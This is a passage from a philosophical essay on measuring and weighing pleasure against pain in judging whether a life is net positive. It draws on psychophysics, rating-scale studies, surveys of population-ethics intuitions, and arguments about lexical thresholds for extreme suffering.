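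You would have to match the unpleasantness of the cold, not just the strength of the sensation. *Psychophysical evaluation of pain and olfaction* notes that pain of a given intensity is less unpleasant in childbirth than in cancer. In *The validation of visual analogue scales as ratio scale measures* (1983), chronic pain patients and healthy volunteers rated heat of 43 to 51 degrees Celsius applied to the forearm for five seconds. Their ratings of unpleasantness rose much more steeply with temperature than their ratings of the sensation's strength. Doubling the strength of the stimulus would multiply the unpleasantness rating by about 14 (an exponent of 3.8) and the sensation rating by about 4 (an exponent of 2.1).

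Describing intensities in words is a poor substitute for matching them, because the meaning of "very strong" depends on what is being described. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Magnitude* reports a lecture in which the psychologist Linda Bartoshuk discussed a woman who calls the pain of childbirth "very strong" and later says the same of a cup of tea. The woman means very strong for a pain and very strong for tea. A "very strong" pleasure and a "very strong" pain could therefore differ greatly in intensity, and so could two people's "very strong" pains.

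Woodard imagined that the pleasure of a warm bath was as intense as the pain of being cold to a certain degree, and asked whether 30 minutes of both would make his life better or worse overall. He couldn't reach a confident answer. He also suspected that when he judged the two to be equal in amount, he was already judging how much they were worth to him. If so, the exercise is circular, because he would have picked the degree of cold whose badness cancels out the goodness of the bath. Woodard allows that other people may be better at this, or that laboratory methods may help.

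Matching in a laboratory would be more precise, but it might still be circular. When people turn up a tone to match how unpleasant the cold is, they may be reporting how much they want the cold to stop. According to a popular theory that Bain and Brady describe, an experience is unpleasant because the person wants it to end, so there would be nothing else to report. Even if this theory is right, a desire for a pain to stop might matter more than an equally strong desire for a pleasure to continue. It makes sense to speak of equal amounts of pleasure and pain, but nobody has a reliable way to find them.

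Comparing pleasure and pain is especially hard for the worst pains. Tomasik observes that most of us wouldn't accept torture in return for an equally long experience of any joy we have known. There may be no human pleasure as intense as the pain of being burned alive. An equal amount of pleasure would then have to last longer, so the comparison would rely even more heavily on Bentham's multiplication of intensity by duration.

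All this concerns a single person. Woodard mentions that Narens and Skyrms are more sceptical about matching in *The pursuit of happiness* (2020), which argues that comparisons between people depend on the formation of conventions. Their 2019 article shows the problem with simply adding up different people's feelings. Suppose one option gives Eve 2 units of pleasure and Adam 1 unit of pain, while another gives Eve 1 unit of pleasure and Adam nothing. Both options total +1. But each person's unit is arbitrary, so we may multiply all of Adam's numbers by 10, which lowers the first option's total to −8, or divide them by 10, which raises it to +1.9. The second option's total stays at +1 either way. Skyrms and Narens find no sensible way to combine one person's pleasure with another's pain. This is a serious problem for governments and charities, but not for judging Joan's life, because if one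 unit covers all her feelings, changing it can't turn a net positive life into a net negative one.

### One dimension or two

Bain and Brady point out that someone might be able to feel pleasure and pain at once, just as an object can be both red and cuboid. This would be impossible if the two were opposite ends of a line with indifference in the middle, as many people picture them. Someone with sensitive teeth who eats ice cream puts up with a pain for the sake of a separate pleasure. People who enjoy painfully hot curries are harder to explain, because the pain seems to be part of what they enjoy.

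Psychologists have studied the same question about happiness and sadness. *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?* (Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo, 2001) compares two models. In James Russell's model, any degree of happiness excludes sadness. In John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson's evaluative space model, positive and negative feelings come from partly separate systems, which usually change in opposite directions but can be active together.

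The wording of a survey can make people appear to have mixed feelings when they don't. When Carroll and Russell showed people a seven-point scale from "not happy" to "happy", most put neutral near the middle, and all gave the lowest unlabelled point a name like "sad". Someone who is only sad might therefore give a low but positive rating for happiness. To avoid this, Carroll and Russell first asked people whether they felt happy, then asked only those who said yes to rate how happy they were. They did the same for sadness. With these questions, 11% of people reported feeling both happy and sad.

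Larsen and colleagues asked people the same kind of questions in more emotional situations: just after watching the tragicomic film *Life Is Beautiful*, moving out of a dormitory or graduating from college. Many reported feeling both happy and sad, whereas most people in ordinary situations reported only one. Larsen and Hershfield (2021) explain that the researchers chose occasions when they suspected feelings would be mixed. The results are therefore evidence that people can have mixed feelings, but not that they often do. Berrios, Totterdell and Kellett (2015), in *Eliciting mixed emotions*, combined 63 experiments that tried to produce such feelings and found an average effect of 0.77 standard deviations, which is moderate to large. The effect was similar for different mixtures, such as happy with sad and fearful with happy.

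People who report both feelings at once, such as new graduates, may be switching quickly between them. Larsen and colleagues mention rats that tasted a mixture of sugar and bitter quinine and alternated rapidly between the reflexes for accepting and rejecting food. This hardly matters for a net judgement, provided we count each feeling for as long as it lasts.

More importantly, a single rating can hide a mixture of pleasure and pain. Suppose that during Joan's illness a visit from her daughter gives her 5 units of pleasure an hour while she is in 4 units of pain. If she subtracts the pain from the pleasure, she will rate the hour +1, the same as an hour of mild contentment. But if pain counts double, the hour with her daughter comes to −3, while the contented hour stays at +1. Someone who recorded only the net ratings could not make this correction later.

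Pleasure and pain could share a unit even if they are separate dimensions, just as we measure both height and width in centimetres. If they instead lie on one line, a step below the middle may not be the same size as a step above it.

### Whether ratings understate extreme feelings

Even if we can compare pleasure with pain, adding up ratings would be a mistake if a pain rated 8 is much more than twice as intense as a pain rated 4. In *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, Gómez-Emilsson (2019) proposed that ratings compress the extremes, so felt intensity rises much faster than the numbers do. In the version he later developed with Percy, the most intense pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest ones, and common enough to matter. The usual reading of a scale from 0 to 10 allows a factor of only 10.

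They tested this in a small online survey. People recalled their most intense and second most intense pains, rated each from 0 to 10, and said how many times worse the most intense one was. They answered the same questions about pleasures. Among 77 usable responses, the median ratio was 2 for both pain and pleasure. But the average ratings were 9.1 for the worst pain and 7.7 for the second worst, which would make the worst only about 1.2 times as intense. Of the 65 people whose answers about pain were consistent enough to compare, 86% gave a larger ratio than their ratings implied, as did 88% of the 64 people with comparable answers about pleasure.

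If intensity doubled with every step from the mildest experience to the most intense, an experience seven steps above another would be 128 times as intense. But the survey asked only about the top of the range, so it doesn't show that the doubling continues lower down. People also exaggerate when they describe terrible events, and some respondents found the questions confusing. Twelve of the 77 rated their second-worst pain higher than their worst.

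On some pain scales, high numbers are meant to represent far more intense pain than lower ones. On one scale for cluster headaches, a 10 is supposed to be ten times as intense as a 5. The entomologist Justin Schmidt, who rated insect stings from his own experience, equated ten honey bee stings with one harvester ant sting, and ten harvester ant stings with one bullet ant sting. These comparisons are judgements by people who know such pains well, not measurements.

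The labelled magnitude scale gives more moderate ratios. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* describes it as apparently a ratio scale. One version puts barely detectable pain at 0.014, weak pain at 0.061, strong pain at 0.354 and the most intense sensation imaginable at 1. On this version, the most intense sensation imaginable is about 16 times as intense as weak pain and 71 times as intense as barely detectable pain.

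Hospital patients provide the most direct evidence against strong compression. In *The Linearity of the Visual Analogue Scale*, patients in severe acute pain marked its intensity on a line from 0 to 100. Their average mark was 84 at first and 42 for half as much pain. Once they had satisfactory relief, the average had fallen by 75%, to 21, and they estimated that 77% of the pain had gone. *Acute Pain Management*, a clinical guideline, cites similar findings for milder pain after surgery. However, *Psychometric Properties of the Pain Numeric Rating Scale* cites two statistical analyses which concluded that such ratings are not linear, and *Measuring pain and nociception* recommends treating numerical pain ratings only as a ranking. Patients may also find "half as much pain" by halving the number, in which case we learn little from their answers about how the pain felt.

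There is also an evolutionary argument against extreme intensities. If more intense feelings use more energy, they should have evolved to be only as strong as needed to make us act. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that many separate causes of pain or pleasure occasionally coincide, so we may need a much larger range than we normally use. Neither argument settles how large the range is.

They suggest that the evidence can be reconciled if ratings are roughly linear up to about 8 and each point above that covers a larger change in feeling. They recommend that researchers check whether their results would hold if going from 8 to 10 were as large a change in feeling as going from 0 to 8.

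Whether a period of life is net positive can depend on how we assume intensity varies with the rating. Suppose someone spends 100 hours at a rating of +3 and 10 hours at −9. The table gives the total under three assumptions. Negative ratings follow the same rule as positive ones, with a minus sign.

| Felt intensity | Hour at +3 | Hour at −9 | Total for all 110 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the rating | 3 | −9 | +210 |
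| Equal to the rating up to 8, then 4 units per point | 3 | −12 | +180 |
| 2 to the power of the rating, minus 1 | 7 | −511 | −4,410 |

In the last row, the 100 good hours add up to 700 and the 10 bad hours to −5,110. Because there are ten times as many good hours, the total is negative if an hour at −9 is more than ten times as intense as an hour at +3. That ratio is 3 if ratings are linear and 73 under the exponential formula. So we can't judge whether these 110 hours were net positive by adding up the ratings unless we know roughly how ratings relate to feelings.

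That is no reason to believe the formula. It fits the survey of extreme experiences fairly well, because ratings of 9.1 and 7.7 would make the worst pain about 2.6 times as intense as the second worst, close to the factor of 2 that people reported. But it fits the hospital patients' ratings very badly. It predicts that a pain half as intense as one rated 84 out of 100 would be rated about 74, and the patients' average was 42. The rule in the middle row predicts about 48, much closer to the patients' average, but it makes the worst pain in the survey only 1.6 times as intense as the second worst.

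The formula magnifies extreme joys as much as extreme suffering, so it isn't biased towards suffering. Ten hours at +9 and 100 hours at −3 would come to +4,410. If Joan's scores were ratings of this kind and 5 meant zero, the formula would raise her total from +52 to +72, because her joys were further from zero than her illness. If 6 meant zero, it would lower her total from −24 to −90.

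## Whether pain counts for more than an equal amount of pleasure

Suppose we could measure every feeling in someone's life and found 60 units of pleasure and 30 units of pain. If one unit of pleasure offsets one unit of pain, the life comes to +30. If it takes two units of pleasure, the life comes to 0, and if it takes three, it comes to −30. People could therefore agree about everything this person felt and still disagree about whether the life was net positive.

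The total is the pleasure minus the exchange rate times the pain, so a life is net positive only if the rate is below the ratio of pleasure to pain. That ratio is 2 in this life and about 3.2 in Joan's, which has 76 units above a zero of 5 and 24 below it. A life with ten times as much pleasure as pain is net positive at any rate below ten, and one with more pain than pleasure is net negative unless pleasure counts for more than pain. The exchange rate matters for lives between these two.

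### Four claims about pain

People who say that pain matters more than pleasure may mean that pain is more intense. Mathison thinks humans can feel pains far more intense than any pleasure. A massage eventually stops being pleasant, but each additional match held against the skin adds to the pain. If he is right, lives may contain more pain than we would otherwise suppose, but a unit of pain could still count for exactly as much as a unit of pleasure.

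The exchange rate depends on a different claim, that a pain is worse for someone than an equally intense pleasure is good for them. If this claim is true, 10 units of pleasure from a favourite song and 10 units of pain from a stubbed toe would together leave you worse off than having neither.

Many philosophers have instead made claims about what we should do. W. D. Ross, whom Mathison quotes, thought we may hurt one person only if doing so gives someone else substantially more pleasure. Karl Popper wrote that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, whereas nothing similar calls on us to make a contented person happier. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, treats questions about which actions are right as a separate branch of ethics from questions about which states of affairs are good or evil.

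A case from Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, which Mathison also discusses, shows how we can have a stronger duty to provide one benefit than another of equal size. A healthy young woman learns that she will soon develop either a slight impairment or a very severe one, with an even chance of each. She can have either a treatment that would cure the slight impairment or one that would somewhat reduce the severe one, but not both. In surveys, people are generally indifferent between the treatments, which suggests that the two benefits are equally large. But when some people will develop the slight impairment and others the severe one, respondents would rather treat one person with the severe impairment than a few hundred with the slight one. If the benefits really are equal, this preference must come from what we owe to people who are worse off.

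Psychologists have also found that people dislike losing something more than they like gaining it. This is easy to confuse with the claim that pain counts for more than pleasure, but a loss can be the end of a pleasure, with no pain involved, and a gain can be relief from a headache. Someone could hate losses and still think that an hour of pain is no worse than an equally intense hour of pleasure is good.

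### Anaesthesia and a drug that gives joy

G. E. Moore thought pain "a far worse evil than pleasure is a good", while Sidgwick thought they counted equally. Mathison complains that neither justified his view. Moore did observe that ethics would be simpler if pain and pleasure were symmetrical, but that this is no reason to think they are. That seems right, but it isn't evidence that they are asymmetrical.

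Hurka's *Asymmetries in Value* (2010) treats goods and evils as pairs, such as pleasure and pain or virtue and vice, and asks whether both members of a pair have equal weight. Hurka thinks pain outweighs equally intense pleasure. To make sense of "equally intense", he points out that we can compare the intensity of the pain of torture with that of the pleasure of eating a jelly bean, and suggests that a pleasure and a pain of similar intensity take up a similar amount of our attention. Attention is a rough guide at best, since a dripping tap can hold our attention without being very unpleasant. A defender of symmetry could also accept that pain makes the world worse by more than equally intense pleasure makes it better, but deny that this holds for how good a life is for the person living it.

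In *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), Jamie Mayerfeld imagines a drug without drawbacks that gives people a joy as intense as the pain that anaesthesia prevents. It seems clear to him that providing the drug would be less important than providing anaesthesia. Woodard, who quotes the passage, warns that when we ask what to provide or prevent, we tend to mix up value with duty, and says we should compare outcomes instead.

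Mathison does this by imagining that the same person gets anaesthesia at one time or the euphoria drug at another. If equal amounts of pleasure and pain count equally, the drug and anaesthesia should be equally good for that person, and inventing one would be as great an achievement as inventing the other. But the thought of an operation without anaesthesia horrifies us, while hardly anyone minds going without a euphoria drug.

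Someone who believes in symmetry can reply that we aren't comparing equal amounts. Mathison accepts Mayerfeld's conclusion, but he doubts that we can imagine a joy as intense as the pain of being cut open. If we can't, we are comparing an agony with a smaller joy, even if the example stipulates that they are equal. Unlike the joy drug, anaesthesia also makes many life-saving operations possible, so we may value it for more than the pain it prevents. Both problems would shrink if we compared a mild headache with an equally mild pleasure, but then it is much less obvious that the headache counts for more.

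Mayerfeld also argues that we can become indifferent to missing future happiness but not to the prospect of future pain. Mathison tests this with a variation on one of Parfit's cases. A patient wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether he has already had an agonising operation or is still waiting for it. He would much rather have had it already, and learning that it was still to come would fill him with dread. If the procedure instead caused equally intense joy, he would prefer it to be still to come, but learning that it was over would disappoint him only mildly.

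This difference in our attitudes is real, and it seems to occur with milder feelings as well as extreme ones. But dread and disappointment are reactions to news about pain and pleasure, and they may not be proportional to how bad or good the experiences are. The patient would also be relieved to learn that the agony was in the past, though it makes his life worse by the same amount whenever it happens.

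### Whether badness grows faster than intensity

Mathison thinks it is better to ask separately how the badness of pain and the goodness of pleasure change with intensity than to compare pleasure with pain. For pain, he uses another of Mayerfeld's examples. Someone lives a whole life of persistent bleakness, without close friends, diversions or any sense of accomplishment, but with enough security and stoicism to limit her misery. Mayerfeld judges that, as far as suffering is concerned, this life would be less bad for her than twelve hours of extreme torture.

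Mathison doesn't think the same is true of pleasure. Twelve hours of the most intense euphoria would not be better than a lifetime of mild pleasures such as back rubs, films and decent meals. He concludes that the badness of pain grows faster than its intensity, but that the goodness of pleasure does not.

If so, there is no single exchange rate between pain and pleasure. Suppose the 30 units of pain in the life described above were 30 hours at an intensity of 1, each as bad as an hour of equally mild pleasure is good. The life's total is then +30. Now suppose the pain were instead three hours at an intensity of 10, each 30 times as bad as an hour at an intensity of 1. They count for −90, so the life's total is −30, though the amount of pain is the same.

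The argument still depends on how intense torture is. A 70-year life with 16 waking hours a day has about 409,000 of them. For twelve hours of torture to be worse than that many hours of bleakness, each hour of torture would have to be about 34,000 times as bad as an hour of bleakness. If torture is also 34,000 times as intense, badness could be proportional to intensity, but few people would put its intensity that high. If torture were 100 times as intense as bleakness, its badness would have to grow somewhat faster than the square of its intensity.

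So differences in quantity probably can't explain the whole judgement. But this also makes the judgement look less reliable, because nobody can hold 409,000 bleak hours in mind and compare them with twelve hours of torture. The difference between pain and pleasure is also less clear than Mathison suggests. Many people find the hedonists' claim about the long-lived oyster absurd because they don't think any amount of faint pleasure could be better than eighty excellent years. Those years contain more than pleasure, but these people may be as reluctant to add up mild pleasures as Mayerfeld is to add up mild suffering.

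### How pleasure and pain work

In *The Asymmetry Thesis*, Shriver (2012) argues from empirical research that most ways of treating pleasure and pain as symmetrical contributors to welfare are implausible. He also thinks giving up symmetry would help solve several problems in theories of welfare and beneficence.

Findings about the brain can show that pleasure and pain are not mirror images, but it is harder to infer from them how much pleasure it takes to outweigh a given pain. A gas heater and an electric heater work differently, but they can warm a room equally well. Tomasik presents the dispute as a dialogue. The defender of symmetry says that we can turn most features of pain into features of pleasure by "flipping the sign", for example by changing a negative evaluation into a positive one. The opponent answers that some features, such as the hormones that accompany suffering, have no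 opposite. The defender replies that the brain's evaluation is what matters, and that hormones don't make suffering bad.

The defender's reply succeeds against arguments that rely only on differences in mechanism. To support a higher exchange rate, a finding would have to concern something that makes pain bad. For example, it might be relevant if we could ignore most pleasures but not equally intense pains, since pains would then intrude on the rest of our lives in a way that pleasures do not.

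*Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being* (2025) argues that pain is partly self-defeating because it motivates us to pursue some end and also distracts us from pursuing it. A toothache makes you want to find a dentist, but it also makes it hard to concentrate on finding one. Some pleasures are partly self-defeating too. The paper argues that this conflict is nearly unavoidable in any system that has to alert us to problems and also direct us towards solutions, because a signal strong enough to interrupt whatever we are doing will also tend to interrupt our response to the problem.

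This gives a plausible reason why an episode of pain usually does more harm than an equal episode of pleasure does good. But the article's explanation is that pain is *instrumentally* bad, meaning bad because of its effects. A defender of symmetry can accept this and still hold that pain and pleasure count equally in themselves. If pain stops Joan from enjoying a book or finishing her accounts, a complete record of her life already contains less pleasure and achievement, so giving pain extra weight as well would count the same harm twice.

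The self-defeat argument matters more when the record is incomplete. Someone who knows only how much pleasure and pain a person felt, and believes that other things also affect welfare, may reasonably give pain extra weight to allow for what it disrupted. The right amount of extra weight would vary, because pain disrupts less when someone is lying in bed with nothing to do than when they are trying to look after a child.

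### What evolution might explain

Pain may also seem to matter more because of how we evolved. An animal that dies from an injury loses all its future offspring, while a single mating adds comparatively few. A strong aversion to injury would therefore have helped our ancestors more than an equally strong attraction to mating. That could explain why the worst pains are more intense than the greatest pleasures, and perhaps also why we give pain more weight when we think about value.

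In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng used an evolutionary model to compare suffering and enjoyment in nature. In the model, animals that survive and mate feel enjoyment, those that fail suffer, and both feelings use up resources. Since most animals fail, Ng concluded that suffering probably predominates. Zach Groff and Ng corrected an error in the model in *Does Suffering Dominate Enjoyment in the Animal Kingdom?* (2019). The corrected model leaves open which predominates.

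Enjoyment can balance suffering even when most animals fail, as a simplified example shows. Suppose nine animals in ten fail, the gap between how success and failure feel motivates them, and the resources a feeling uses are proportional to the square of its intensity. Producing a given gap then takes the fewest resources when enjoyment is nine times as intense as suffering, because so few animals feel enjoyment. The enjoyment from one success equals the suffering from nine failures. If resource use is instead proportional to the cube of intensity, enjoyment is only three times as intense, and total suffering is three times total enjoyment. If resource use rises more slowly than the square, total enjoyment exceeds total suffering.

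Ng's model concerned how much suffering there is, so even the original version would not have shown that suffering counts for more than an equal amount of pleasure. The evolutionary explanation is more relevant to the exchange rate if it undermines our intuitions. If our ancestors benefited from treating pain as especially important, we would probably feel that it counts for more whether or not it does.

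Carl Shulman's *Are Pain and Pleasure Equally Energy-Efficient?* (2012) suggests that our evolutionary history, not the nature of pleasure, limits how much pleasure humans can feel. By default, Shulman expects the most efficient way of producing pleasure to yield as much pleasure per unit of energy as the most efficient way of producing pain yields pain. He sees no problem with the idea of pleasures so intense that a combination of them with great pains would be satisfying on balance.

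The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* responds that Shulman assumes symmetry rather than arguing for it. It adds Simon Knutsson's point that producing a lot of pleasure per unit of energy is not the same as producing very intense pleasure. Even if the best possible pleasure were as intense as the worst possible pain, the pain might still count for more. Some people report that pain seems more important to them even when they compare it with a clearly more intense pleasure. Evolution may also have biased us in the other direction, by giving us such a strong urge to survive that we too readily believe good things make up for suffering.

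These replies show that the evolutionary explanation doesn't establish an exchange rate of 1. It does weaken the intuitive support for a higher rate, but it's hard to say by how much, because a bias in favour of survival could partly offset this effect. Shulman's point about possible pleasures also helps little in judging actual lives, because Joan's summer in Norway would be no better if some future being could feel a joy as intense as the pain of torture.

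### What people say when asked to trade

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked Americans recruited online how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering. In the first study, 474 people imagined a world of 1,000 inhabitants. Some read that each inhabitant was either always extremely happy, as if falling in love, or always extremely unhappy, as if being tortured. Others read that every inhabitant alternated between the two states. Participants then gave the percentage of happy people, or of happy time, that would make it better for the world to exist than not.

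The answers averaged about 75% in both versions, or three times as much happiness as suffering. Participants who were more reluctant to relive their worst day in exchange for reliving their best one asked for slightly more happiness. But torture may be more intense than falling in love, so the researchers ran two more studies.

In the second, 356 people saw a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss imaginable, with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. The researchers varied whether the happiness and the suffering were mild or extreme. In the third, 278 people read that both feelings were mild and of exactly the same intensity, and that the inhabitants would regard an hour of one followed by an hour of the other as neither good nor bad.

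| Happiness and suffering compared | Average share of happiness required | Happiness per unit of suffering, by people or time |
|---|---|---|
| Love and torture, different people | 76% | 3.1 |
| Love and torture, within each life | 75% | 3.0 |
| Extreme happiness, extreme suffering | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82% | 4.5 |
| Extreme happiness, mild suffering | 62% | 1.6 |
| Mild happiness, mild suffering | 65% | 1.8 |
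| Mild and equally intense, different people | 62% | 1.6 |
| Mild and equally intense, within each life | 60% | 1.5 |

The last two rows come closest to an exchange rate because they hold intensity fixed. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people give suffering more weight, and don't just imagine it as more intense. But participants were split, which the averages don't show. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants treated happiness and suffering as equal or almost equal by answering 50% or 51%. In the second study, only about 20% of those who compared mild happiness with mild suffering did so.

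It is also unclear what the participants were judging. If the inhabitants regard equal amounts of pleasure and pain as neutral, it is odd to say that lives with 55% happy time are bad for them. Caviola and colleagues point out that this is not a contradiction, since people can think a life is morally negative even if the person living it disagrees. But then the participants may not have been judging what is good for the person. Some may also have wanted a margin of safety before approving of a whole world.

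The second study gives another reason for caution. If "mild" means one point on the scale and "extreme" means 100, participants thought that 4.5 people at +1 could outweigh one person at −100. A unit of suffering would then count for less than a twentieth of a unit of happiness. Yet they thought it took 1.6 people at +100 to outweigh one at −1, which would make a unit of suffering count for 160 units of happiness. No single ratio fits both answers. Participants evidently considered intensity, but gave it far less weight than this scale would imply.

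A further study about adding people gave different results again. Its 157 participants imagined a world of a million inhabitants in a neutral state and rated how much better or worse it would become if one more person joined. On a scale where 4 meant "equally good", the average rating was 5.06 for adding someone at +100 and 3.08 for adding someone at −100. The two judgements were about equally strong, which surprised the researchers. But the scale had only seven points, which left participants little room to show that they considered one change several times as important as the other.

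People become far more cautious when they imagine causing the suffering themselves. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman in which 14 people could press a button to give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All of them refused, and none would have pressed it for less than 800 minutes of pleasure. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* discusses a pilot in which Caviola and colleagues asked 172 people how many happy people a new world would need before they would push a button to create it. The median answer was 100 for each unhappy person. Refusing to press such a button may reflect a duty not to cause harm, so these figures are weak evidence of how much pleasure it takes to outweigh pain within a life.

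Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, praises the research's design and statistics but notes that framing effects are hard to avoid and that some results seem to contradict each other, which makes the research easy to quote selectively. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill reported that people were as positive about adding a happy person as they were negative about adding an unhappy one. Vinding agreed that this was accurate for one question but objected that it was misleading about the research as a whole, because participants had asked for more happiness than suffering even at equal intensities.

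In reply, MacAskill pointed to a later chapter, where he argues that on a range of moral views one unit of pain should count for more than one unit of pleasure. The future would then need considerably more goods than bads to be positive. He did not return to the survey. Both philosophers agree that pain may deserve extra weight, though Vinding also doubts that goods can outweigh extreme suffering at all.

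Vinding's argument about the survey is stronger, at least for judging a single life. How much happiness makes up for suffering within a life is a different question from whether it is good to add a happy person to the world, and participants who answered the first question mostly wanted more happiness than suffering. At their average rate of about 1.5 for mild, equally intense feelings, the life with 60 units of pleasure and 30 of pain comes to +15. At the rate of 3 they gave for love and torture, it comes to −30. But if they gave the higher rate only because torture is more intense than love, using it would count that difference twice, since the 30 units already include it.

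## Whether some suffering cannot be outweighed

Some philosophers believe in a lexical threshold, a level of suffering that no amount of good can offset. The word "lexical" refers to how dictionaries order words, by first letter and then by later letters only when the first ones match. Similarly, we would compare two lives first by how much extreme suffering they contain, and consider the rest only if they tied.

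The threshold may depend on amount as well as intensity. Knutsson (2016) distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the view. In the strong version, even the smallest amount of such suffering outweighs any amount of good. In the weak version, some larger amount does, so enough good might make up for a second of torture but not for a day of it.

The claim that some suffering cannot be outweighed can mean that no other good in the same life can make up for it, or that no good in other people's lives can. Only the first claim bears directly on whether a life is net positive. Vinding (2020), in *On purported positive goods "outweighing" suffering*, cites Richard Ryder and Stevan Harnad as accepting that pleasure can outweigh suffering within a life but not between lives. Their position makes sense, because someone who recovers from a painful operation enjoys the benefit herself, while the victim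 of a Roman circus gains nothing from the crowd's enjoyment. Schopenhauer rejected compensation even within a life, and wrote that his present well-being could not undo his earlier sufferings.

### A happy life with one hour of agony

Suppose Ruth lives happily for 90 years, apart from one hour when fire traps her in a car. She recovers fully and the memory never troubles her. If she is awake 16 hours a day, she has about 526,000 waking hours. If every waking hour except the one in the car is worth +1, her life is net positive unless that hour was more than about 526,000 times as bad as an ordinary hour was good.

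If that hour lies beyond a lexical threshold, her life is net negative and worse for her than an empty life, and another thousand happy years would not change that. Her good years can still make her life better than that of someone who died in the same fire. She also had good reason to go on living afterwards, because the agony was over. But a benevolent caretaker who foresaw the hour and cared only about Ruth would not have let her life begin.

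### Refusals and testimony

In *Would extinction be so bad?* (2021), Crisp asks us to choose between ceasing to exist immediately and an hour of torture by electric shock followed by a period of pleasure and other goods. He thinks it is not unreasonable to believe that no amount of good could counterbalance the hour of torture. Tomasik asked about a shorter agony in a small, unrepresentative online survey. He asked how many extra years of happy, youthful life people would want in return for burning in petrol for one minute, and more than 40% said they would refuse no matter how many years he offered.

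People who have been through extreme pain say that the rest of us can't imagine it. Jacobo Timerman, who survived torture in Argentina, often wondered how to convey the pain and always concluded that he couldn't. Even the sufferers may forget what it was like. The writer Harriet Martineau, who was ill for much of her life, said during a remission that "even memory can lay no hold upon" her earlier pains. Crisp, who quotes both, suggests that we may think extinction is so bad partly because we don't recognise how awful agony is.

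Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, describes a consent-based threshold, on which suffering is unbearable when it is too intense for the sufferer to consent to it. This gives the sufferer's own judgement great authority. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives* points out that someone might judge a trade differently while sitting at a computer than while being tortured, and asks whether any amount of good life would persuade a victim to relive the torture. Neither judgement is clearly more reliable, because a person in agony can hardly think about eighty good years, and a person who has recovered may have forgotten what the agony was like.

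A more basic difficulty is that people might refuse the trade either because no amount of happiness could outweigh the suffering or because it would take a very large amount. If a minute of burning is a billion times as bad as a happy minute is good, it would take about 1,900 years of uninterrupted happiness to make up for it. Few people can imagine so long a life, and some wouldn't want it. So the refusals and the testimony support a very high exchange rate at least as well as they support a threshold. The difference doesn't matter in practice for Ruth, because her life is already net negative if her hour is more than 526,000 times as bad as a good hour is good.

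### The sequence argument

The main objection to thresholds uses a series of small steps. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, presents a version by the philosopher Stuart Rachels. Imagine 26 lives of equal length, labelled A to Z, which are neutral apart from the pain they contain:

- Life A contains one year of excruciating agony.
- Life B contains two years of slightly less intense pain.
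- Life C contains four years of pain slightly less intense than that.
- Each later life doubles the duration again and slightly lowers the intensity, until life Z contains about 34 million years of mild pain, like that of a hangnail.

Each life seems worse than the one before it. "Worse than" is transitive if, whenever C is worse than B and B is worse than A, C is also worse than A. If it is transitive, then Z is worse than A, so enough hangnail pain would be worse than a year of torture.

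The argument so far compares pains only with other pains, but it can be extended to challenge the threshold too. Presumably some amount of pleasure would make up for the mild pain in Z. If we add that much pleasure, and a little more, to all 26 lives, Z becomes good. If each life is still worse than the one before it, A is better than Z and so must also be good, which means the pleasure outweighs A's year of agony.

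Rachels and the philosopher Larry Temkin respond to such sequences by giving up transitivity. Nebel's variations show why this won't save the threshold. If no pleasure can outweigh the agony, A is bad even with the pleasure added. Anything worse than a bad life is surely bad, so B, which is worse than A, is also bad, and so is every later life through Z. But Z was good, so anyone who thinks that pleasure can outweigh a hangnail but not that agony must deny that every step makes things worse.

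Justin Klocksiem denies a step by distinguishing mere discomfort, such as a mosquito bite, from genuine pain, such as a skinned knee. In a passage that Knutsson quotes, he says that a long enough episode of genuine pain is worse than any amount of discomfort. But the faintest pain and the strongest discomfort feel almost the same, and it is hard to believe that a difference we would barely notice could matter more than any difference in duration.

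Some sequences are easier to resist because they describe the cause of a pain rather than how it feels. One starts with burning at 500 degrees Celsius for a day, continues with 490 degrees for ten days, and ends with 50 degrees for 10⁴⁵ days. Vinding replies that anyone exposed to 50 degrees for that long would eventually feel far worse than mild discomfort. This reply works well against this sequence, but not against Rachels's, which specifies the intensity of the pain itself.

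Another reply relies on the weak version of the threshold. In *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (2020), Vinding uses a result by Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz to show that the two ends of a series can differ radically without an equally radical difference between any two neighbouring items. Suppose three seconds of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one or two seconds are not. Consider the series that runs from a stubbed toe to one second of torment, then two, then three. Enough instances of each item are at least as bad as one instance of the next, yet no number of stubbed toes is as bad as three seconds of torment.

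This works only if seconds of torment do more harm together than apart. Otherwise, if a million stubbed toes are at least as bad as one second of torment, three million should be at least as bad as three seconds. Within one person, the seconds may well do more harm together, because a pain we can bear briefly may become unbearable when it continues. But the series also goes straight from a stubbed toe to torment. If we add many intermediate pains, and can rank every amount of each, some amount of one pain in the series must still be worse than any amount of the next milder one.

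The most promising reply is that the threshold is vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but we don't conclude that a single grain is a heap. Nebel tentatively suggests that the sequence argument contains the same kind of mistake. Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, examines the related idea that statements can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. It could be completely true that enough torture is worse than any amount of mild discomfort, but true only to a small degree that enough of one pain is worse than any amount of a slightly milder one. He finds that the sequence argument is valid on several strong definitions of transitivity and invalid on weaker ones. He tentatively suggests that most of the definitions that make it valid are implausible.

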